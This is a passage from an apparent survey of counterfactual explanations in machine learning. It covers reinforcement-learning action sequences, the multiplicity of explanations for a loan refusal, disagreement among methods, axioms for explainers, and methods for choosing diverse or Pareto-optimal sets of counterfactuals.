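Here, a is the action taken at this step, b is any other action, R is the immediate reward, and P is the counterfactual probability of moving to the next state s'. The sums run over all possible next states. Suppose keeping the action gives a reward of 2 now and 9 later on average, while the best alternative gives 3 now but 7 later, partly because it uses up a change. Keeping the action totals 11 and the alternative totals 10, so the program keeps the action and saves the change for a later step.

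This is much faster than checking every possibility. With five states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, the calculation takes on the order of 5² × 11 × 20 × 3 = 16,500 operations, whereas there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three of the 20 actions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people in therapy for depression. Each action was the theme of a weekly session, and the state was one of five levels of severity. With up to three changes, most patients would have done only slightly better, and one in five would have improved by more than 3%. For one patient, who would have improved by 9.5% on average, the method mostly replaced sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, beginning when the depression was getting worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found the suggestion sensible.

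These estimates depend on the noise model, and they may also be confounded. Therapists choose themes to suit their patients, but the state records only a patient's severity, so a theme may look effective because therapists used it with people who were likely to recover anyway. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were useful to therapists.

Even for one patient, the best changes can differ from one draw of the noise to the next. When k was four or less, each patient had fewer than ten distinct explanations on average. In artificial problems with a lot of randomness, the number grew rapidly with k. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k small so that people can look through the results.

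### Searching for ways to avoid a failure

ACTER, the method that Gajcin and Dusparic propose, needs a simulator that it can rewind. In return, it works with continuous actions as well as discrete ones, and lets the user define what went wrong. The definition is a failure function, F(s), which equals 1 if state s counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. An engineer might count only crashes, while a nervous passenger might also count driving too fast. When a failure occurs, the program goes back n steps and searches for a different sequence of n actions. It uses five criteria:

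- **Validity:** the new actions avoid the failure when the program replays the episode with the original chance events.
- **Proximity:** the new actions are similar to the original ones. For discrete actions, this is the share that differ, and for continuous actions it is the average size of the difference.
- **Sparsity:** few actions change.
- **Certainty:** the new actions also avoid the failure in most fresh simulations. The paper's name for this is "stochastic uncertainty", although higher values are better.
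- **Recency:** the changes come late in the sequence, as they tend to in people's own counterfactual thinking.

ACTER treats chance in both ways. Suppose a tomato plant dies in sunny weather, and the program tests giving it more water at the start. The change is valid if the plant would have survived the same sunshine. The change's certainty is the share of simulated weather conditions in which the plant survives with the extra water.

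For discrete actions, proximity is sparsity divided by n, so the two criteria always rank sequences in the same order. The printed formula for recency is missing a factor. It multiplies the number of changed actions by 2/(n(n + 1)), so changing the first action scores the same as changing the last. The multiplier would make sense if each change were weighted by how many steps it came before the failure, because 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. With n = 5, changing only the last action would then score 1/15, or 0.07, and changing only the first would score 5/15, or 0.33, where lower is better. The experiments probably used this weighting, because methods that changed exactly one of five actions had average scores between 0.09 and 0.31, whereas the printed formula would always give 0.07.

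No single sequence is likely to be best on every criterion. Suppose one sequence changes a single action and avoids a crash in 70% of fresh simulations, while another changes two actions and avoids it in 90%. Neither is better on both criteria. A third that changes two actions and avoids the crash in 60% is worse than both and can be discarded. The sequences that remain after all such comparisons form the Pareto front, and ACTER returns all of them for the user to choose from.

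It finds alternative sequences with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with slightly altered copies of the original actions. In each round, the algorithm pools the old and new sequences and sorts them into layers. The best layer contains sequences that no other sequence beats, the next contains those beaten only by sequences in the best layer, and so on. It fills the next generation from the best layer downwards. If a whole layer doesn't fit, it selects those with the fewest similar sequences, which keeps the options varied. Validity is required, so the trade-offs involve only the other four criteria.

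Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes in simulated motorway driving, going back five steps from each. It found at least one sequence for 89% of the crashes, and an average of 2.36 per crash. The best of five simpler methods, which randomly replaced actions the policy had been unsure about, found one for 53%. ACTER's sequences changed about 1.5 actions on average and avoided a crash in 85% of new simulations.

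The car had five possible actions at each step, so there were only 3,124 alternative sequences per crash. ACTER's settings allowed it to try about 300. Checking all of them would have shown whether the other 11% of crashes were unavoidable or whether the search had missed a solution.

In a farming simulation, ACTER found a sequence of alternative actions for each of 62 dead plants, but the reported certainty was 0.0 for every method that found any sequences. If that figure is right, the alternative actions would have saved the plants only in the weather that actually occurred.

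### Whether the alternatives help people

Gajcin and Dusparic also ran an experiment in which 60 people studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations. For each crash, they had to say which action to change to prevent it and what the car should have done instead.

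Seeing the alternative actions made almost no difference to performance. The group that saw them identified the right action in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for the other group, and corrected it in 17.03%, compared with 18.5%. But those who saw the alternatives were more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.0342) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable.

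This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes counterfactual action sequences will teach people how an agent fails, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The test used new crashes, whereas a counterfactual action sequence applies to one particular crash, and an engineer investigating that crash would have the answer. The test also had no group without explanations, so both kinds of explanation might have helped equally.

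The evidence of false confidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers compared eight ratings, including confidence, and with that many comparisons one or two may reach significance by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, and none of the eight results meets the resulting threshold of 0.006. The finding deserves attention mainly because, as Gajcin and Dusparic point out, an earlier study of classifiers found something similar.

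### Showing the rejected action

Another approach is to show what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it did not choose. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, make a simulated car take its second-best action for one step, then let its policy drive for seven more. A video shows the actual car alongside a red rectangle that marks where it would have gone. This is meant to reveal the agent's preferences rather than to correct a mistake.

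In the main experiment, 115 people watched cars with learned policies that gave different weights to changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. They had to say which of these had more weight in each car's policy. The table shows how often they were right. The bar charts split an action's Q-value into the parts from each kind of reward.

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary video clips | 31% |
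| Clips with the rejected action | 42% |
| Bar charts of expected rewards | 45% |
| Rejected action and bar charts | 64% |

A second study with 49 people gave similar results for the three kinds of explanation. The combination clearly helped, but the scores for each explanation alone are hard to interpret because guessing would have been right 50% of the time if every question had only two possible answers, as the example in the paper suggests. Many participants still preferred a single explanation. In the second study, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the rejected action alone first.

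Changing a single action often makes no visible difference. A car that changes lanes against its policy may change back. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing several actions in a row, as *TalkToAgent* does.

### Changing the policy or explaining its reward

A counterfactual action sequence leaves the policy as it was, so the agent may make the same mistake again. COUNTERPOL, the method in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, instead changes the policy to reach a target return. In one example, the original policy for a simulated moon lander had an average return of 50. With a target of 150, the lander came down more steadily, slowed before touching the ground and landed between two flags. With a target of −50, it landed too far to the right. Comparing the versions gives a developer an idea of which behaviors matter most.

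However, the procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest change. The penalty for departing from the original policy made it hard to reach the target, so the program regularly replaces the original with the latest version and measures the penalty from there. Many small changes can then add up to a large one. The paper also proves that, when the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to a standard family of training methods. In that case, the explanation is only a better-trained agent, and a person still has to work out what changed. The researchers compared the versions themselves and did not test whether other people could.

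Sometimes the fault is in the reward rather than the policy. Designers often find it hard to write a reward that captures what they want, so they have a program learn one from people's behaviour or ratings. The learned reward may be a neural network that nobody can read. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain such rewards with pairs of trajectories that start from the same state. If a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and would have got 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a person can guess that the learned reward penalises swerving.

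Their program looks for pairs with very different rewards but similar events. It also prefers short trajectories that begin at an important decision, that the trained policy could plausibly produce, and that don't repeat earlier examples. The researchers tested the pairs on a neural network instead of people. After training on 800 pairs from a simulated rescue in a burning building, the network predicted the rewards of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. Its predictions were much worse when it trained on randomly chosen pairs.

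A large difference in reward was the most helpful property, while a preference for short trajectories had little effect. People may well need short trajectories more than the network did, because a network can compare 46 features of a trajectory at once. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the explanations would help a person find a flaw in a learned reward.

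## Why one decision has many counterfactual explanations

ACTER often found several action sequences that would have avoided the same crash. Decisions made in a single step also have many counterfactual explanations. Even though the lender's rule only adds up three features, a refusal has far more counterfactual explanations than the applicant would want.

### Counting the lender's counterfactuals

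Suppose the applicant's income can rise by 0 to 40 thousand in steps of 5 thousand, their time in the job can grow by 0 to 8 years in steps of one year, and the late payment can stay or be removed. That makes 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 combinations. The applicant needs 20 more points, and each step in income or time adds 5. If the late payment stays, the applicant needs at least four steps in total. Ten of the 81 combinations have fewer than four, so the lender would approve the other 71. If the late payment is removed, two steps are enough. Three combinations have fewer than two, so the lender would approve the other 78. In total, the lender would approve 149 of the 162 combinations.

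Most of the 149 ask for more than necessary. Someone who earned 40 thousand more and stayed eight more years would get the loan, but half of either change would have done. A change is minimal if reducing any part of it would lead to a refusal. Eight of the 149 are minimal:

| Extra income | Extra years | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 thousand | 0 | stays |
| 15 thousand | 1 | stays |
| 10 thousand | 2 | stays |
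| 5 thousand | 3 | stays |
| 0 | 4 | stays |
| 10 thousand | 0 | goes |
| 5 thousand | 1 | goes |
| 0 | 2 | goes |

The number of minimal changes depends partly on the units. If the lender measures income in single thousands and time in the job in months, there are 32.

The number of minimal changes that would reverse a decision can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model gives one point for each yes on n yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least n/2 points. Someone who answered no to everything must change at least half of the answers, and any half will do, so each way of choosing half the questions is a separate minimal change. There are 6 ways with 4 questions, 252 with 10, 184,756 with 20, and about 155 million with 30. Each additional pair of questions multiplies the number by almost four. But if the model approved only people who answered yes to everything,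 this person would have exactly one minimal change, however many questions there were.

### Where the alternatives come from

The eight changes all lead to one outcome under one model, and a different contrast outcome would have its own set of changes. If the lender offered a lower interest rate to anyone who scored at least 80, the applicant would need 40 more points, and 16 other changes would be minimal within the same limits. Wachter and colleagues noted that a person may want any of several outcomes and that each may be reachable in several ways. Choosing an outcome is harder when a classifier has many classes. Someone who asks why a model classified a handwritten digit as a 4 could be asking about any of nine alternatives. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, each with ten classes, and tried every possible target class.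 They describe the choice of target as critical but underexplored.

Replacing the model also changes which counterfactuals exist, because a different model has a different decision boundary. The distance measure, search method and random seed only affect which of the existing counterfactuals a person sees. For the lender's applicant, Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and a preference for sparsity each led to a different counterfactual.

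Many searches start from random points or make random changes, so two runs of the same program on the same case can return different explanations if their random seeds differ. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) call the variety that a single algorithm can produce the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Explanations also vary between algorithms. When Goethals and colleagues collected explanations from ten algorithms for one applicant in Australian credit data, the results varied widely.

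### How much the methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured this disagreement. They trained a neural network and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 of each model's decisions with ten counterfactual methods and, for comparison, two methods of other kinds, SHAP and Anchors. This produced 192,000 explanations.

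In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow working in local government did not earn more than $50,000 a year. To reverse the prediction, two versions of the NICE method changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC, a method by Martens and Provost, left her capital gains at zero and changed six other features, which produced a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who was listed as both never married and a wife. CBR found no counterfactual. Together, the other nine methods changed 13 of the 14 features.

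Across all the data, an average of 62% of the features appeared in at least one of the ten counterfactuals for a random forest's decision, and 63% for a neural network's. For 99.6% of the features, at least one method gave a counterfactual that left the feature out, so a provider with all ten methods could leave almost any given feature out of an explanation. This figure is high partly because many counterfactuals are short. A single counterfactual that changes two features out of 20 leaves out 90% of them.

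Comparing pairs of methods gives better evidence. DiCE and the proximity version of NICE both look for small changes, but for random forests, NICE left unchanged an average of 55% of the features that DiCE changed, and DiCE left unchanged 54% of those that NICE changed. The proximity and sparsity versions of NICE, which share a search procedure, differed much less, with corresponding figures of 17% and 8%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the programs search, even when they have similar aims.

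The length of the explanations also matters. GeCo changed 74% of the features on average, and the sparsity version of NICE about 15%, so GeCo inevitably mentioned many features that other methods didn't. The type of model made almost no difference, but the share of features that appeared in at least one counterfactual ranged from about 20% to 100% depending on the dataset. Brughmans and colleagues found no property of the data that explained this variation.

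Stefanowski (2026) reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that even very similar methods still produce significantly different counterfactuals.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A lender can usually choose among several models that are about equally accurate but decide some cases differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity or predictive multiplicity. Training the same neural network from two different random starting points can be enough to cause it.

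Suppose a second rule predicts repayment as accurately as the lender's own, but gives 3 points for each year in the job instead of 5 and approves anyone who scores at least 56. The applicant scores 40 + 6 − 10 = 36 and is again 20 points short. Only two of the eight minimal changes would work under this rule: 20 thousand more in income, or 10 thousand more in income and no late payment. The other six rely on extra years in the job, which now earn fewer points.

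A bank can also let several models vote. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models refuse an applicant and two approve, so the bank refuses. Each of the three refusing models has its own counterfactual, but each counterfactual fails on one of the other two. Showing all three therefore means giving advice that some of the refusing models would reject, and the bank has nothing to show if it requires advice to work on all three. That requirement may be too strict, since the applicant needs only a majority of the five models.

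Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the models and the counterfactuals together. Their program treats each conflict as an attack by one argument on another, for example when two models disagree about the applicant or a model rejects another's counterfactual. It then searches for the largest group of models and counterfactuals that can defend itself against such attacks. When they also ranked the five models by accuracy and simplicity, the program selected the two approving models, and the applicant got the loan. The explanations for the decision are then consistent, but the bank has overruled a majority of its models partly because their counterfactuals conflicted, and those conflicts have no obvious bearing on whether the applicant would repay.

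Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder recourse becomes when several models have to accept it. One test used 24 linear models with similar accuracy on German credit data and let applicants change their features only up to a fixed total distance. Within that limit, an average of 92.5% of applicants could get approved by a single model. Only 64.4% could get approved by all 24 models when they could make a different change for each, and 57.2% could do so with one change. Most of the loss therefore came from the strictest models, and little came from having to find a single change that worked for all of them. With a limit two and a half times as large, Jabbari's algorithm found a common change for 99.7% of applicants.

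The algorithm proposes a change, gives more weight to the models that rate it worst, and proposes another. Jabbari also tested the algorithm's recommendations on 50 new models of the same kind. With linear models and the larger limit, all 50 accepted the recommendation for 99% of the applicants. With neural networks and an intermediate limit, all 12 networks that the algorithm had seen accepted its recommendation for 94% of the applicants, but all 50 new networks accepted it for only 20%. The new networks had different starting points and used different subsets of the features. On data about criminal defendants, the corresponding figures were 92% and 90%. Agreement among a dozen networks therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one the lender trains will accept the same change.

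This doesn't make the original counterfactual false as an explanation of the model the lender used. But no counterfactual explains why the lender used that model when an equally accurate one might have approved the loan.

### Nine axioms and five types

Since different methods give different answers, one might hope to write down what a good explainer should do and derive the right answer from that. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that some reasonable requirements conflict. An explainer, in their sense, is a function that takes a classifier and a factual case and returns a set of explanations. Each explanation is a set of feature values, such as "hot" for temperature. They state nine axioms:

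| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case has at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision have the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that all cases with that decision share. |
| Sceptical Validity | Any case that differs from this one in exactly the values listed has another decision. |
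| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every case with the values listed has another decision. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the values listed into this case changes its decision. |

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
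| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy all the axioms in any of these seven combinations:

1. Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
2. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
3. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
4. Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
5. Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
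6. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
7. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The example of the friend's outing is enough to prove the sixth. An explainer has to obey the axioms for every classifier, so a single classifier on which they conflict shows that no explainer can obey them together. The classifier in this example chooses the mountain in two cases, on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing and on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing.

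1. By Success, the mild day has at least one explanation. Call it E.
2. By Equivalence, E also explains the freezing day, because the decision is the same.
3. By Feasibility, E contains only values from the mild day, "mild" and "climbing". It also contains only values from the freezing day, "freezing" and "skiing".
4. The two days have no value in common, so E is empty.
5. Non-Triviality forbids an empty explanation, so no explainer satisfies all four axioms.

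All seven conflicting combinations of axioms include Success, which requires an explainer to give an answer every time, as people expect. The other eight axioms don't conflict without it, because an explainer that never returned an explanation would have nothing that could violate them.

Groups of compatible axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons list the case's values whose absence would change the decision, while sufficient reasons list values whose presence would change it. Reasons can be global, covering a decision wherever it occurs, or local, covering a single case.

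| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without these values has this decision. | Beach: hot |
| Local necessary | Changing exactly these values, in any way, changes this decision. | Mountain on a mild day with a climber: mild |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values has this decision. | Cinema: freezing and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that this case lacks. | Cinema on a freezing day with a reader: hot |
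| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into this case changes its decision, but other cases with them may keep it. | Cinema on a freezing day with a reader: skiing |

Nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. In the last example, a preference for skiing would have changed the decision from the cinema to the mountain, but on a mild day a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema. Similarly, an income of 60 thousand would get the lender's applicant approved, but someone with that income, a late payment and no time in the job would score only 50. If nobody could have more than one late payment, an income of 70 thousand would be a sceptical sufficient reason, because it would guarantee approval whatever the other features were. This explanation is more informative, but the income it gives is 10 thousand more than this applicant needs.

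Amgoud and Cooper think people would generally prefer necessary reasons, which tend to be shorter and fewer, but they did not test this. A hot day with a climber has one global necessary reason and eight global sufficient ones. But necessary reasons often don't exist. The refused applicant has none, because any feature or combination of features could change in a way that still led to a refusal. For example, income could fall. This partly explains why methods use the weakest type, which always exists unless the programmer forbids some changes.

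Another of their theorems shows that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible sets of values, with those that would change the decision above all others, and returns the top ones. Minimising distance gives one such ranking, and minimising the number of changed features gives another. The axioms do not favour either, so choosing between them requires some other criterion. Listing every explanation and choosing afterwards is not always practical. For classifiers written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features, finding even one explanation is NP-hard for four of the five types, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

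### Whether multiplicity is a defect

All eight minimal changes would have led to approval, and they don't contradict one another. Brughmans and colleagues stress that a valid counterfactual cannot be wrong, although it may be useless to the person who receives it. They see strong disagreement between explanations as a sign that no single one captures the whole decision. On this view, the variety reflects real alternatives, and an applicant who can't get a raise may be able to wait instead. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals might often help more than the closest one. Goethals and colleagues point out that variety also helps developers look for faults in their own company's model.

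The opposing argument is that when a decision has many valid explanations, the decision itself does not determine which one a person hears. Two applicants with identical records could receive different explanations for the same refusal because the program generating them started from different random numbers. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing which features to highlight gives decision makers unchecked power. How much this matters depends on whether the two sides want the same outcome. Brughmans and colleagues borrow a distinction between cooperative settings, such as a doctor and patient who both want the patient to recover, and adversarial ones, such as a bank and a customer it has refused, where the bank can pick whichever explanation suits it.

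Both arguments are right, but they apply to different sources of multiplicity. The lender's rule allows eight routes to approval, so an explanation that shows only one leaves something out. Differences caused by a random seed or a search method reveal nothing about the rule, and a provider could remove them by fixing both in advance. That would make the explanations consistent, but not necessarily well chosen. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that other kinds of explanation also lack an agreed target, since what counts as a good one depends on the definition and on how a programmer implements it.

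For the lender, one statement could replace all eight: the applicant is 20 points short, each extra 5 thousand of income or extra year in the job adds 5 points, and removing the late payment would add 10. This works because the rule is simple. There is usually no such short statement for a neural network with thousands of weights.

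## Choosing a few counterfactuals for one decision

When no short statement covers a decision, the explanation provider has to pick a few counterfactuals from many. Given a set C of candidates, the provider must choose a subset S of at most k counterfactuals that is as useful as possible to the person who receives it. The hard part is measuring how useful a set is when the provider knows little about that person.

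Showing a few counterfactuals may be better than showing only one or a great many. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that medical students were likely to misunderstand a complex concept if they learned it from a single analogy. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) cites psychological studies in which people made worse choices when they had too many options.

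The simplest method is to rank the candidates and show the k best, but a ranking scores each candidate separately. Of the eight minimal changes for the lender's applicant, the three nearest all remove the late payment. If the applicant really did pay late, all three fail for the same reason. Showing only those three would leave out two lower-ranked options that are still available to the applicant, earning 20 thousand more or spending four more years in the job.

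The provider therefore has to judge whole sets, and there are far more sets than candidates. The eight minimal changes form 56 sets of three, and the 149 combinations that the lender would approve form 540,274 sets of three. Researchers have mainly tried choosing options that differ from one another, choosing a good compromise between several criteria, and choosing a set that is likely to include an option the recipient can carry out easily.

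### Options that differ from one another

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, which rewards diversity directly. The program fills a square table, or matrix, K with the similarity of every pair of counterfactuals in the set:

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and two that are four steps apart have a similarity of 1/5. The diversity of the set is the determinant of K, a standard way of reducing a square matrix to one number. For three counterfactuals whose pairs have similarities a, b and c, it works out as

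det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

If two of the three are identical, the determinant is 0. If all three are very far apart, it is close to 1.

The three nearest options for the lender's applicant are 2, 2 and 4 steps apart. Their pairwise similarities are therefore 1/3, 1/3 and 1/5, and the determinant is 1 + 0.04 − 0.11 − 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.78. The table compares them with three other sets, all of which include 20 thousand more in income and four more years in the job.

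| Set | Steps between pairs | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| The three nearest | 2, 2, 4 | 0.78 |
| 20 thousand more; 4 more years; 10 thousand more and no late payment | 3, 7, 8 | 0.92 |
| 20 thousand more; 4 more years; 10 thousand more and 2 more years | 4, 4, 8 | 0.92 |
| 20 thousand more; 4 more years; 5 thousand more, 1 more year and no late payment | 5, 5, 8 | 0.94 |

The last set has the highest determinant of all 56.

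Diversity alone would favour extreme changes, so DiCE balances it against validity and proximity. It looks for the k counterfactuals that together minimise

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y') + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The loss is zero once the model gives the contrast outcome with a small margin, because pushing its output further would only make the changes larger. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much proximity and diversity count, respectively. In the lender example, the three nearest options average 3 steps from the applicant, and those in the second row average 3.67. If λ₂ is 1, the second row scores better than the three nearest only when λ₁ is below about 0.2. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5, though for distances on a different scale. So a program that rewards diversity can still return three versions of the same advice if its programmer gives proximity too much weight.

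Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, generating up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all of them were valid and distinct. A simpler method, which repeats an ordinary search from random starting points, often found the same counterfactual more than once. When it was used to generate ten counterfactuals per case on data about criminal defendants, most of its results were duplicates or invalid. In exchange for greater diversity, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original cases.

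The researchers also estimated how much a person could learn from a set. They wrote a program that used only the original case and the counterfactuals as examples, and gave each new case the same decision as the most similar example. With ten counterfactuals or fewer, it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. A varied set evidently contains a lot of information about the model, but people may not extract it in the same way.

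Recent papers still use the determinant. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) penalises sets by 1 − det(K), and *GradCFA* (2026) describes another method that maximises det(K).

### Different features, same obstacle

A set can score high on diversity and still offer little real choice, because the determinant measures how far apart the options are, regardless of who could use them. Of the two sets with determinants of 0.92, one has an option for an applicant who can get the late payment removed from the record and the other doesn't, but their determinants differ only in the fourth decimal place.

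DiCE's own output has the same weakness. Mothilal and colleagues used it to find changes that would make a model predict an income above $50,000 for an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education. One of the four counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. A programmer can prevent this by specifying which features DiCE must not change, and Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to do so.

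Laugel and colleagues distinguish diversity in feature values from diversity in actions. Raising income by 20 thousand and raising it by 30 thousand involve different values but the same kind of action, so an applicant who can't get a raise can't use either option. Of the 33 methods in their survey, 24 produce diversity in feature values. Laugel and colleagues argue that this helps users mainly as a rough substitute for diversity in actions, although it may help a developer who wants to see more of the decision boundary. They classify Ustun and colleagues' flipsets as having diversity in actions, because each option changes a different combination of features.

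Dividing up the data space does not prevent near-identical counterfactuals either. In *DCFO*, Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025) explain why a program has flagged a case as an outlier, such as an odd temperature reading from a factory sensor. They split the space of possible readings into regions and return at most one counterfactual from each. But neighbouring regions share a border, so counterfactuals from different regions can still be almost the same.

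Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, measured how much choice such sets give. They compared four methods: DiCE; LiCE, which looks for likely profiles near the person; MIO, which is LiCE without the preference for likely profiles; and their own method, TRD. The three existing methods could each return up to ten options. The table shows results on census data, where the task was again to reach a predicted income above $50,000. Diversity is the average share of features on which two options differ, and a strategy is a distinct combination of features to change. Coverage is the share of people who received at least one option that was valid, respected the limits on what can change and was causally consistent.

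| Method | Diversity | Usable options | Strategies | Actionable | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.62 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 43% | 60% |
| LiCE | 0.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 89% |
| MIO | 0.19 | 9.7 | 2.5 | 100% | 97% |
| TRD | 0.27 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

LiCE's ten options were all versions of the same advice. DiCE had the highest diversity, but more than half of its counterfactuals broke the limits on what people could change. On German credit data, only 0.4% of DiCE's counterfactuals were actionable, and only one person received anything usable. That result depends as much on the limits as on DiCE. When Stępka and colleagues ran DiCE on German credit data with only one feature off limits, all 20 of its counterfactuals for each person were actionable.

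TRD doesn't have a separate reward for diversity. It starts with a learned probability distribution p of people who had the better outcome, and adjusts it for the person x who needs an explanation:

p(x') × exp(−δ × total change − ν × number of features changed)

The weight δ makes large changes less likely, and ν makes changes to many features less likely. If δ is 1 and ν is 0, a profile three steps away is 2.7 times as likely as an equally common one four steps away. After ruling out forbidden changes, the program draws 10,000 profiles from the adjusted distribution and discards any that the model would still refuse or that break known causal rules. It then groups similar profiles and returns the most central one from each group. The number of groups depends on the person, so someone with only two realistic options needn't receive ten.

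When Sabu and colleagues replaced the grouping with a random choice from the same pool, the options were about as diverse but less plausible. The diversity came from drawing many realistic profiles, and the grouping removed repetitive and odd options. However, the test still defined a strategy as a combination of features, and nobody asked people whether the strategies felt like different choices.

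### Compromises between criteria

A provider can instead score each candidate on several criteria and keep the Pareto front, as ACTER does for action sequences. Suppose the lender scores the eight minimal changes by how many steps they take and how many features they change. Four remain:

- 20 thousand more in income (four steps, one feature)
- four more years in the job (four steps, one feature)
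- 10 thousand more and no late payment (three steps, two features)
- two more years and no late payment (three steps, two features)

Each of the other four is worse than one of these. For instance, the counterfactual with 10 thousand more and two more years changes two features in four steps. The one with 10 thousand more and no late payment also changes two features but takes fewer steps.

Stępka and colleagues use an ideal point to choose a single answer from the front. The ideal point is an imaginary candidate with the best value that any real candidate achieves on each criterion, and the program picks the real candidate closest to it. For the lender, the ideal point is three steps and one feature. All four candidates miss it by one unit on one criterion, so the program would need another rule to break the tie.

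Stępka and colleagues collected candidates from nine existing methods and scored them on proximity, on distance to real cases, and on how many similar real cases the model puts in the contrast class. In their example from census data, the nine methods returned 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old self-employed man. Five were invalid, and another 18 changed his race, sex or country of birth. Of the remaining 59, 13 were on the Pareto front. The one closest to the ideal point changed only his capital gains, from zero to $17,327.

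The printed example seems to contain two mistakes, neither of which affects the method. It describes a change from a high predicted income to a low one, which extra capital gains are unlikely to cause. The chosen counterfactual's scores for distance to real cases and for similar cases also appear to be swapped, because as printed they would be among the worst available. The counterfactual counts as actionable because it doesn't change any of the forbidden features, but few 24-year-olds can decide to make $17,327 on investments.

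Across four datasets, keeping only the candidates on the front removed about 83% of the valid and actionable ones. The ideal-point choices had the best average rank over seven quality measures, and random choices from the same pool of candidates were never better on any measure. But the ideal-point choices were sometimes complex. On German credit data, they changed about six features on average, compared with two for DiCE, because the number of features changed wasn't among the three criteria.

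Stępka and colleagues present the ideal point as a way to choose without asking users for their preferences. But they note that the version that did best on most datasets amounts to adding up the three scaled scores with equal weights. Equal weights are also a guess about what people care about. To test how much this mattered, they simulated users with 136 different sets of weights. On the census data, their method's choice was the best available for about 85% of these users. The exceptions were mainly users who cared almost entirely about one criterion. All the simulated users judged counterfactuals by the same three scores, though, and a real applicant is more likely to ask whether a raise is possible.

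Removing the candidates that lose to others can discard the option someone needs. Suppose the lender's applicant did pay late, could get a raise of 15 thousand at most and could wait one year. Their only route is to do both, which takes four steps and changes two features, so the front leaves it out. The lender could avoid this by treating income, time in the job and the late payment as separate criteria, but then none of the eight minimal changes beats another, so the front doesn't narrow them down. Stefanowski acknowledges that a front may remain too large for a user to examine, and that there are no clear guidelines for choosing the measures.

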